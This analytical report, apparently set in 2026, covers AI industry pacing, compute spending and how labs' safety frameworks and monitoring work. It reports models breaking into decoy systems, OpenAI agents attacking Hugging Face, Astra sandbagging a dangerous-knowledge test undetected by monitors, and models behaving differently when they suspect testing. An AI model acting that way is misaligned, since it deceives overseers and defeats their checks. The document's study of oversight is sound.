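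Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of 2023. He thought they could use the time well with current models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. Outlook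 India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Business Today mentioned Amodei's appeal alongside the launch and noted that the launch also followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Tech Trenches argued more bluntly that Anthropic released its money-making products on schedule while talking about slowing down.

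Anthropic's defenders can point to Amodei's essay, which says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before its release. Opus 5.5 also got the best results so far on Anthropic's main alignment test. La Gaceta's *Anthropic lanza Claude Opus 5.5 en pleno debate sobre la inteligencia artificial* reports that it tried to break the rules about 85% less often than Opus 5, but that Anthropic admitted the model often suspects it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could get the same score.

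The broader reply is that companies have to slow down together. A company that stops alone for seven weeks can expect to lose a turn in the lead, and its competitors will build the same abilities anyway, but nobody loses their place if all of them stop for that long. However, competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law, which is probably one reason Amodei called some forms of coordination legally challenging and asked for government support. He also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or less careful Chinese projects would overtake them.

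This reply is weak because the others may never agree. President Trump rejected the idea, and Xi Jinping's side called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was an attempt to capture the regulators or an election-season stunt.

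Whether the launch was inconsistent depends partly on what Amodei wanted to slow. He worried first about companies using AI internally to build better AI, and keeping Opus 5.5 off the market would have done little about that. But a launch also brings in money for the next model and gives competitors a reason to hurry. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 matched its existing Fable 5.1 on most work, which makes it sound like a cheaper version of something people already had. Yet the same page called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model", which is hard to reconcile with trying to slow a race.

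### The delay announced in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft. This is probably the delay of more than a month that Anthropic had mentioned in its prospectus in October.

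Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Epoch's figures support him, since six weeks is most of the median lead. Anthropic made the delay alone, which also weakens the claim that developers must slow down together. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

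Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This may be better evidence of its priorities than the six weeks, because transferring engineers and senior leaders indefinitely will also slow its future work. But smaller-scale research has continued and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

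Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had been updating Fable and Mythos in recent months. The company won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it, though it can use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is longer than the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index.

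Investors seemed untroubled, at least by this first delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would have added about $3 billion to a founder's stake of $20 billion. But some of the rise was unrelated to the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes at the close, which forced funds to buy them.

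Outsiders can do little to check the delay. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company itself decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved something, because the prospectus also mentions the delay. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter, and METR has already examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that companies give evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

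Starting pretraining six weeks later doesn't by itself give testers more time. If Anthropic also delays the launch by six weeks, testers will have as long as before, and if it keeps the old launch date, they will have six weeks less. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

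## Computing capacity and capital spending as goals

When Anthropic put off training its next model, it had already promised to pay suppliers about $70 billion over the 12 months from October 2026, mostly for computing. AI companies have to reserve chips and data centres long before they know how much they will need. Their leaders also announce the amounts as goals. The figures are so large that some people, including Amodei, suspect certain leaders simply like big numbers.

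### Chips, gigawatts and dollars

Companies describe computing capacity in chips, gigawatts or dollars, which don't convert neatly into one another. A chip count is the easiest to picture, but a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so people often use "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would do the same work. Gigawatts measure how much electricity a data centre can draw, not how much work its chips do with it. A dollar figure may cover a building, the chips inside it or many years of rent.

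Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and has 300 megawatts of power, and that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for it under a contract that runs to May 2029. That comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, and about $68,000 per chip per year. This cost estimate may be too high, because Observer's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Charts Leaner A.I. Strategy as IPO Race With OpenAI* (2026) describes the same payment as covering SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, in the plural.

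### From announcement to operation

Capacity is announced when a company makes a plan public, contracted when it signs a binding agreement, financed when someone has provided the money, and operating when the chips are running. News reports often add up capacity at different stages as if it were all the same.

An announcement can come months before a contract. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* noted that in early December, Nvidia's finance chief told investors the two companies still had no definitive agreement.

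Anthropic's deal with the chip designer Broadcom went the other way, with the contract first. In March 2026 the companies agreed that Anthropic could cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes. The public learned the size of the order on 29 September, when Reuters reported from a confidential prospectus that Anthropic owed about $161.2 billion on equipment leases. On 26 October Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* expects deliveries to begin in 2027. So the project has a contract for $161 billion and finance for $63 billion, but the newly financed equipment isn't running yet. (The two sums aren't strictly comparable, since lease payments normally include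 interest.)

The lenders also have some protection if Anthropic stops paying, because Broadcom will make up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Anthropic warns investors that some partners may be unable to raise the money to buy chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

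A company can avoid most of this wait by renting a data centre that is already running. Anthropic did so in May 2026, when it took all of the capacity at Colossus 1.

### The leaders' goals and the capacity that runs

Altman has set the largest goals with a schedule of any of these leaders. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post of September 2025, he wrote that OpenAI wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. That November he put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, which the factory would produce in about two weeks. OpenAI's announced partnerships come to more than 30 gigawatts, about sixteen times its 2025 capacity, according to The Decoder (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand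 the risks"*).

In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's Prometheus data centre would exceed one gigawatt and start up in 2026, and that another, Hyperion, could grow to five gigawatts over several years. He compared the area of one of the sites to a large part of Manhattan and cited a forecast that Meta would be the first lab with a gigawatt cluster.

Musk posted in January 2026 that Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. But in September, Epoch AI listed it as the largest operating AI data centre by power capacity at about 946 megawatts, which meant that none had reached a gigawatt by Epoch's figures. Musk and Epoch may have measured different things, such as the power a site can draw and the power its working chips use.

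Musk has also set a goal in chips, writing in July 2025 that xAI aimed to have the equivalent of 50 million H100s running within five years. At Colossus 1's rate of power per chip, that would take about 68 gigawatts, or 40 times SpaceX's total capacity at the end of September 2026. Musk expected chips to become much more efficient, but even a fivefold improvement would still require eight times that capacity.

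Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and aims for more than 15 in 2028, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information.

### Capital expenditure at the largest companies

Capital expenditure shows what companies are building now better than announcements do, because it records money they have spent. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent a combined $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. They could spend as much as $740 billion in the full year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

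| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | over $50 billion | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $175 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | about $150 billion |

The forecasts come from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, which also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027.

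These companies used to pay for such projects easily out of their profits. In the third quarter, only Microsoft still had money left after its capital spending. Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time since the company went public in 2012. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its results.

SpaceX spends less than any of the four but plans the steepest increase. It expects to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, Finance.ua reports. The 2027 figure is nearly five times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so SpaceX will need much more revenue or a great deal of outside money.

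### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its future spending appears mainly as commitments to suppliers. Journalists have published at least five totals for these commitments, from $518 billion to more than $900 billion.

| Total | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September 2026 | Expected spending with six partners over a decade |
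| $542–567 billion | After the 26 October filing | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity for 2028–2031 |
| Up to $807 billion | 26 October | Press tallies that include conditional and maximum amounts |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases running to 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Later in the listing process | Long-term purchase commitments and leases |

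CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks down the lowest total by partner. Anthropic expected to spend $161.2 billion with Broadcom, $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $84.5 billion with xAI, $31.4 billion with Microsoft and at least $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. About 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The AMD and xAI contracts, which Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice, make up almost exactly the other 20%.

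Some of the increase came from bigger deals. By early November the limit on spending with SpaceX's AI unit had risen to $120.5 billion and commitments to Google to about $121 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Microsoft's minimum had risen to $44.9 billion. But these three increases add up to only about $60 billion.

A wider definition explains most of the rest. If the $895.4 billion includes the full amounts for Broadcom, Google, SpaceX, Amazon and Microsoft, about $338 billion is left for other companies, presumably including the owners of data centres that Anthropic will lease for up to 20 years. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says the $518 billion and $807 billion totals are based on different definitions and aren't interchangeable.

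Anthropic has further plans worth $150 billion to $175 billion that have no fixed dollar commitment, according to Mint, and even the largest total excludes them. These plans include the reserved capacity counted in the $542–567 billion total, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* explains. So a smaller total can include deals that a larger one excludes.

The due dates matter more than the total for judging the pressure on Anthropic. About half of the $895.4 billion, $447.5 billion, is due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027. The rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

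### Do leaders want size for its own sake?

Amodei has made the accusation most openly, though without naming Altman. At a conference in December 2025, as Sources reported, he said that some companies were "YOLOing", or betting recklessly, and that a person who "just likes big numbers" may go too far. He had already told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that data-centre deal announcements were "kind of frothy". Amodei competes with the people he criticised, so his comments are weak evidence of their motives.

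The most obvious reason for leaders to want a lot of computing is that they expect customers to use it. Data centres take one to two years to build, and Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. According to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*, the company planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but by May it was growing at a pace that would have made it 80 times as large over the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, connects this unexpected demand to the Colossus 1 deal. A cautious forecast can cost money too, because computing rented at short notice can be expensive. Anthropic rented $5 billion of it in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

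Labs also use computing for research. Models trained with more of it have generally been better, so a leader who expects this to continue will want more chips even without new customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that Anthropic spent at least two-thirds of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on training, research and its own use of Claude.

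Big orders help a company bargain with suppliers, some of which invest in their customers. AMD, for example, agreed to supply Anthropic with computing and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. Capacity probably also helps with recruiting, since researchers would rather run an experiment this week than wait a month for chips.

A leader who wanted large data centres for status would probably talk in round numbers, compare them with competitors' data centres, announce projects before he had the money and revise the targets later. Leaders have done all of these things, but each also has a more ordinary explanation.

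The roundness of Altman's gigawatt a week and Musk's 50 million chips is little reason for suspicion, because people usually round off distant goals. A figure such as $111.1 billion looks more careful partly because lawyers had to write it into a contract, though contract figures can be round too, as with Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon.

Comparisons with competitors show more about leaders' priorities. Customers care whether the chatbot works and have no reason to care whether Meta or SpaceX reaches a gigawatt first. Zuckerberg and Musk both presented being first as an achievement in itself. But they may have been speaking to recruits and investors, who do care which company is ahead.

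Announcing a project early can help raise money for it, because a lender may take the project more seriously. A chip supplier may also build more factories after a public promise. But early announcements can mislead. In Zuhair's *Some of These AI Deals Seem a Little Bit Fishy*, Amodei complains that some deals seem to count the same investment twice. This could happen if two partners each announce the full value of one data centre.

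Revised targets are poor evidence, because they have moved in both directions. By June 2026 OpenAI was projecting as much as $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Altman's $1.4 trillion, spread evenly over eight years, would have come to nearly $900 billion by then. OpenAI may have cut its plans, or it may always have meant to spend most of the money in the 2030s. At about the same time, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said her company would spend roughly a third as much as OpenAI, or about $200 billion. She said she would rather have slightly more demand than Anthropic could serve than buy computing it couldn't pay for, Observer reported. Five months later, Anthropic's commitments up to the end of 2030 were more than double the $200 billion. Vanity is an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic was short of computing at the time.

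Leaders show their priorities more clearly when they have to choose between size and money. Musk rented all of Colossus 1 to a competitor, which he would not have done if he had mainly wanted xAI to have the most computing for its own models. But he still owns the building and can boast about it, and he may have had chips to spare because he had built more than Grok needed.

Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, quotes Dario Amodei as preferring the largest revenue to the largest data centre because revenue is black on an income statement and a data centre is red. The preference is sensible, but it was also convenient for Amodei, because Anthropic expected to overtake OpenAI in revenue and had far fewer data centres.

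Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by expected demand. In April 2026 it raised its spending forecast for the year to as much as $145 billion, although it had no cloud business to rent out spare capacity. Zuckerberg admitted to analysts that Meta lacked "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would grow, and its shares fell more than 6%, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. He was evidently willing to annoy investors to get more capacity. That would fit a desire for status, but also a sincere belief that whoever has the most computing will build the best AI.

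Ordinary reasons are enough to explain most of the spending, though status may well affect how leaders announce their plans, and perhaps which milestone they aim for. Outsiders would have a stronger case that status drives spending if a company kept ordering chips while many of its existing ones sat idle, but companies rarely publish how much of their capacity they use.

### How a computing bill becomes a revenue target

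Whatever the motive for signing a contract, the company has to earn enough to pay it. If it owes B dollars a year for computing and can spend a share s of its revenue on computing, it needs

revenue = B / s

The table applies the 55% share that Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, and a higher share of 70%, to the commitments the company disclosed in early November. It assumes equal annual payments in the later period.

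| Period | Average yearly bill | Revenue needed at 55% | Revenue needed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | $127 billion | $100 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116 billion | $211 billion | $166 billion |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, it would need nearly twice that in the first period and three times that in the second. At the December 2025 conference, Amodei gave the example of a company overextending itself by stacking up deals until it needed "$200 billion a year" by 2027 or 2028, which is roughly what Anthropic's own commitments now imply.

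They may not be reckless, because Anthropic has grown so quickly since then. If revenue kept rising by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would pass an annual pace of $211 billion within three quarters. At 10% a quarter, that would take about three years. Amodei said in December that Anthropic wanted to buy only as much computing as it could afford "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning a result worse than about nine in ten of the outcomes it considers possible. If Anthropic still follows that rule, its leaders must be very confident of revenues close to these. Yet on the day of the listing, he told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much computing Anthropic would need (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult*, 2026).

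The forecast could be wrong for reasons unrelated to the models' quality. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he was confident that extremely capable AI would arrive within a year or two, but much less sure how soon revenue would follow. According to The Indian Express, around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Many of them can spend less in a bad month, when Anthropic would still have to pay most of its computing bill.

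The company has some room for error. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. It can also cancel the SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027. The contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month when SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times.

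At least one of Anthropic's contracts contains a revenue target. The convertible notes for Broadcom carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If Anthropic had issued the full $42 billion, missing them would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would dilute the other shareholders. These terms give executives a reason to press the sales team in a slow year they might otherwise accept.

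Spending commitments also make it more expensive to stop. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, and its commitments for the coming year come to about $8 billion over a period that long. A company that switched off its chips for those six weeks would still owe the money. Anthropic could instead use some of the idle training capacity to serve customers, since it has more demand than it can meet, and so earn money during a delay in training. Delaying the release of a finished model would be harder to afford, because Anthropic would already have paid to train it and couldn't yet sell it.

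## What safety measures count and what they trigger

Holding back a finished model is expensive, so it matters which safety results can lead a company to do it. Frontier developers record a lot of safety data, but a bad result stops a launch only if leaders agreed beforehand that it would, or decide to stop the launch when they see the result.

### What developers record

The examples in this table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the company's August and September 2026 posts about the model. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

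| What developers record | Example | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Astra scored 55.8% on virology laboratory questions; a strong expert scores about 31% | Counts towards a High or Critical rating |
| Misbehaviour in alignment tests | Sol tried to break into a decoy system in 56% of tests, Astra in none | Some alignment tests can block internal use; pass marks unknown |
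| Resistance to misuse | Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests designed to trick it, Sol 59% | Part of the case that safeguards are good enough |
| Misuse detections | Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk; number unknown | More refusals and wider monitoring for those accounts |
| Incidents | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | A pause in some training, and new security rules |
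| Monitoring coverage | All use of Astra with tools | An alert, and a pause if staff can't rule out a real problem |

In the first row a high score is bad news, because it means the model could be more useful to someone making a weapon.

Monitoring coverage is the share of a model's activity that other systems check for signs of trouble. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mainly monitored its internal coding agents and most advanced training runs, not every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rule, which covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI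 estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the monitored activity's computing use, which makes it one of the few safety measures with a published figure for the resources it requires.

Monitors can check all of a model's activity and still miss bad behavior. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of the company's production monitoring flagged almost none of this deliberate underperformance. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra trying to underperform covertly.

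### How Astra got its Critical rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two capability thresholds for each. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

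For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition contains no benchmark score, but automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may meet the definition. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model meets it or needs more study. A second report covers the safeguards. The group advises on whether they are good enough, OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

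Astra went through this process in about four weeks. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that memorized flaws had contributed to the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better than Sol on these too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

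OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and let it work without advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to them. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI announced the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model two days later, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted.

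An outside test was less conclusive. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, up from 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own evidence on hardened targets came mainly from one browser and one operating system, while its definition of the rating uses the word "many". OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but it chose the cautious reading and accepted some commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned customers the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The rating also drew attention to how powerful Astra was, which may have offset some of the cost.

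OpenAI applied the rule about halting development flexibly. It paused the work that failed its new security rules and continued the rest. The rule's wording arguably allows this once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But in 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

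OpenAI also hasn't published a threshold for deciding whether safeguards are good enough. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the trick requests. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the model's refusals, so the risk should be lower. But the framework doesn't specify how low it must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, made the same complaint about the framework's safeguards against misuse.

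### Targets to exceed and gates to pass

Commercial numbers are often described as targets to exceed, and safety numbers as gates to pass. The table compares some of each. "Unknown" means there is no public answer.

| Measure | Numerical target | Deadline | Named owner | Review frequency | Reward attached | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's daily users | Up 5% | End of 2025 | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT | Daily | Unknown | Unknown |
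| OpenAI's rank on LM Arena | First place | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Visitors' votes |
| Anthropic's revenue | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least quarterly | Value of executives' shares | Securities law |
| SpaceX's market value | $7.5 trillion | Unknown | Elon Musk | Every trading day | Part of the condition for 1.3 billion shares | Stock market |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | None; defined in words | Before further development | Safety Advisory Group, then top leadership | Each major new model | Unknown | Irregular tested Astra |
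| OpenAI's monitoring alerts | Within 30 minutes | Already in force | Unknown | Continuous | Unknown | METR and Redwood's pilot review |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | None | Every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Every 3–6 months | Unknown | Required in some cases |
| Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research | Twice the usual rate of progress | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | With each Risk Report | Unknown | Required in some cases |

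In the multitask model, capability thresholds work much like gates, which set a minimum for safety effort but give nobody a reason to go beyond it. A sales team that beats its goal by 10% has done better than one that beats it by 1%, but under the framework itself, a safety team gets no such credit for making safeguards much stronger than required.

Other safety measures work less like gates. OpenAI presents refusal rates and misbehaviour rates as scores that improve from one model to the next, with no known pass mark. Anthropic has deliberately moved towards goals that are not gates. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, it maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable and "not hard commitments". It hopes that publishing them will push staff to do work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive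 and commercial priorities". Some commercial numbers do work like gates, such as the revenue conditions in Anthropic's notes for Broadcom.

The safety rows have more named owners than one might expect, and the revenue row has none, because the companies publish their safety policies and keep their sales targets private. Somebody at Anthropic surely has a revenue target. The reward column is more informative, since public companies must disclose what they pay top executives for. None of the four safety measures has a known reward.

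### How gates move

Companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy tied levels of model ability to required safeguards, and that Anthropic was to pause if it couldn't provide them.

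On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced this with a third version, which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is that a company stopping alone lets the least careful companies set the pace, which is also the reason behind the later calls to slow down together. Anthropic adds that a responsible developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quoted a board member who did not want Anthropic to keep binding itself in advance.

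The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when it already had competitors. It also concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth much. An honest weak promise may still be better than a strong one that the company would drop under pressure. Anthropic did delay its next model in November, though no rule required it to. But staff have now seen that the company can drop a safety requirement before having to meet it.

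Both companies also take their competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other company. The last condition could still permit weak safeguards. If a competitor's model blocked 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition by blocking 25%. Most of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI's own judgment of overall risk. The Safety Advisory Group also considers what other companies' models already make possible whenever it reviews safeguards.

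Anthropic must explain its reasoning if it goes ahead in a dangerous situation partly on the grounds that its own models add little to the risk. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it themselves. The trust therefore has a say in decisions that competition makes tempting.

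A company can also stop tracking a risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, so mass manipulation and disinformation no longer counted as a possible critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would keep studying persuasion and keep banning political manipulation under its other rules.

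The law is beginning to cover some of the same topics. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Judgement about the threshold

Even under a fixed policy, whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the lab counts its answers. OpenAI tested Astra's practical knowledge of biological weapons with 60 multiple-choice questions and an indicative threshold of 80%, or 48 correct answers. Astra answered 38 correctly, but it refused many of the questions, and a model that refuses may know the answer. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 54. With refusals counted this way, Astra crossed the threshold in three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

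OpenAI had less basis for choosing thresholds for the Critical level in biology. It replaced two of its three old tests with three new ones, and it says that choosing a threshold was difficult for several of the tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra did not come close to the threshold on most of the tests. For instance, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 in predicting how small changes affect a protein. The company said it had planned the replacements before testing Astra, and the old tests did have faults. In one, the name of a software variable revealed that only one of the five candidate answers was right.

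Whether a model crosses a safety threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on 26 May. Two weeks later, it wrote in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold. Both statements can be true because the current wording requires a model to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is more than giving significant help. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model. An outsider would have to apply the old wording to the same test results to find out whether the revision affected the outcome.

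### Automated research as a selling point and a warning

Anthropic's prospectus presents the company's use of Claude in its own research and programming as a strength. The company said in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings.

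An investor can read the 26% as a sign that Anthropic will build better models faster and with fewer people. In its safety policy, though, the company treats automated research as a danger because it could lead to every other dangerous ability before anyone is ready. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that probably comes from automation.

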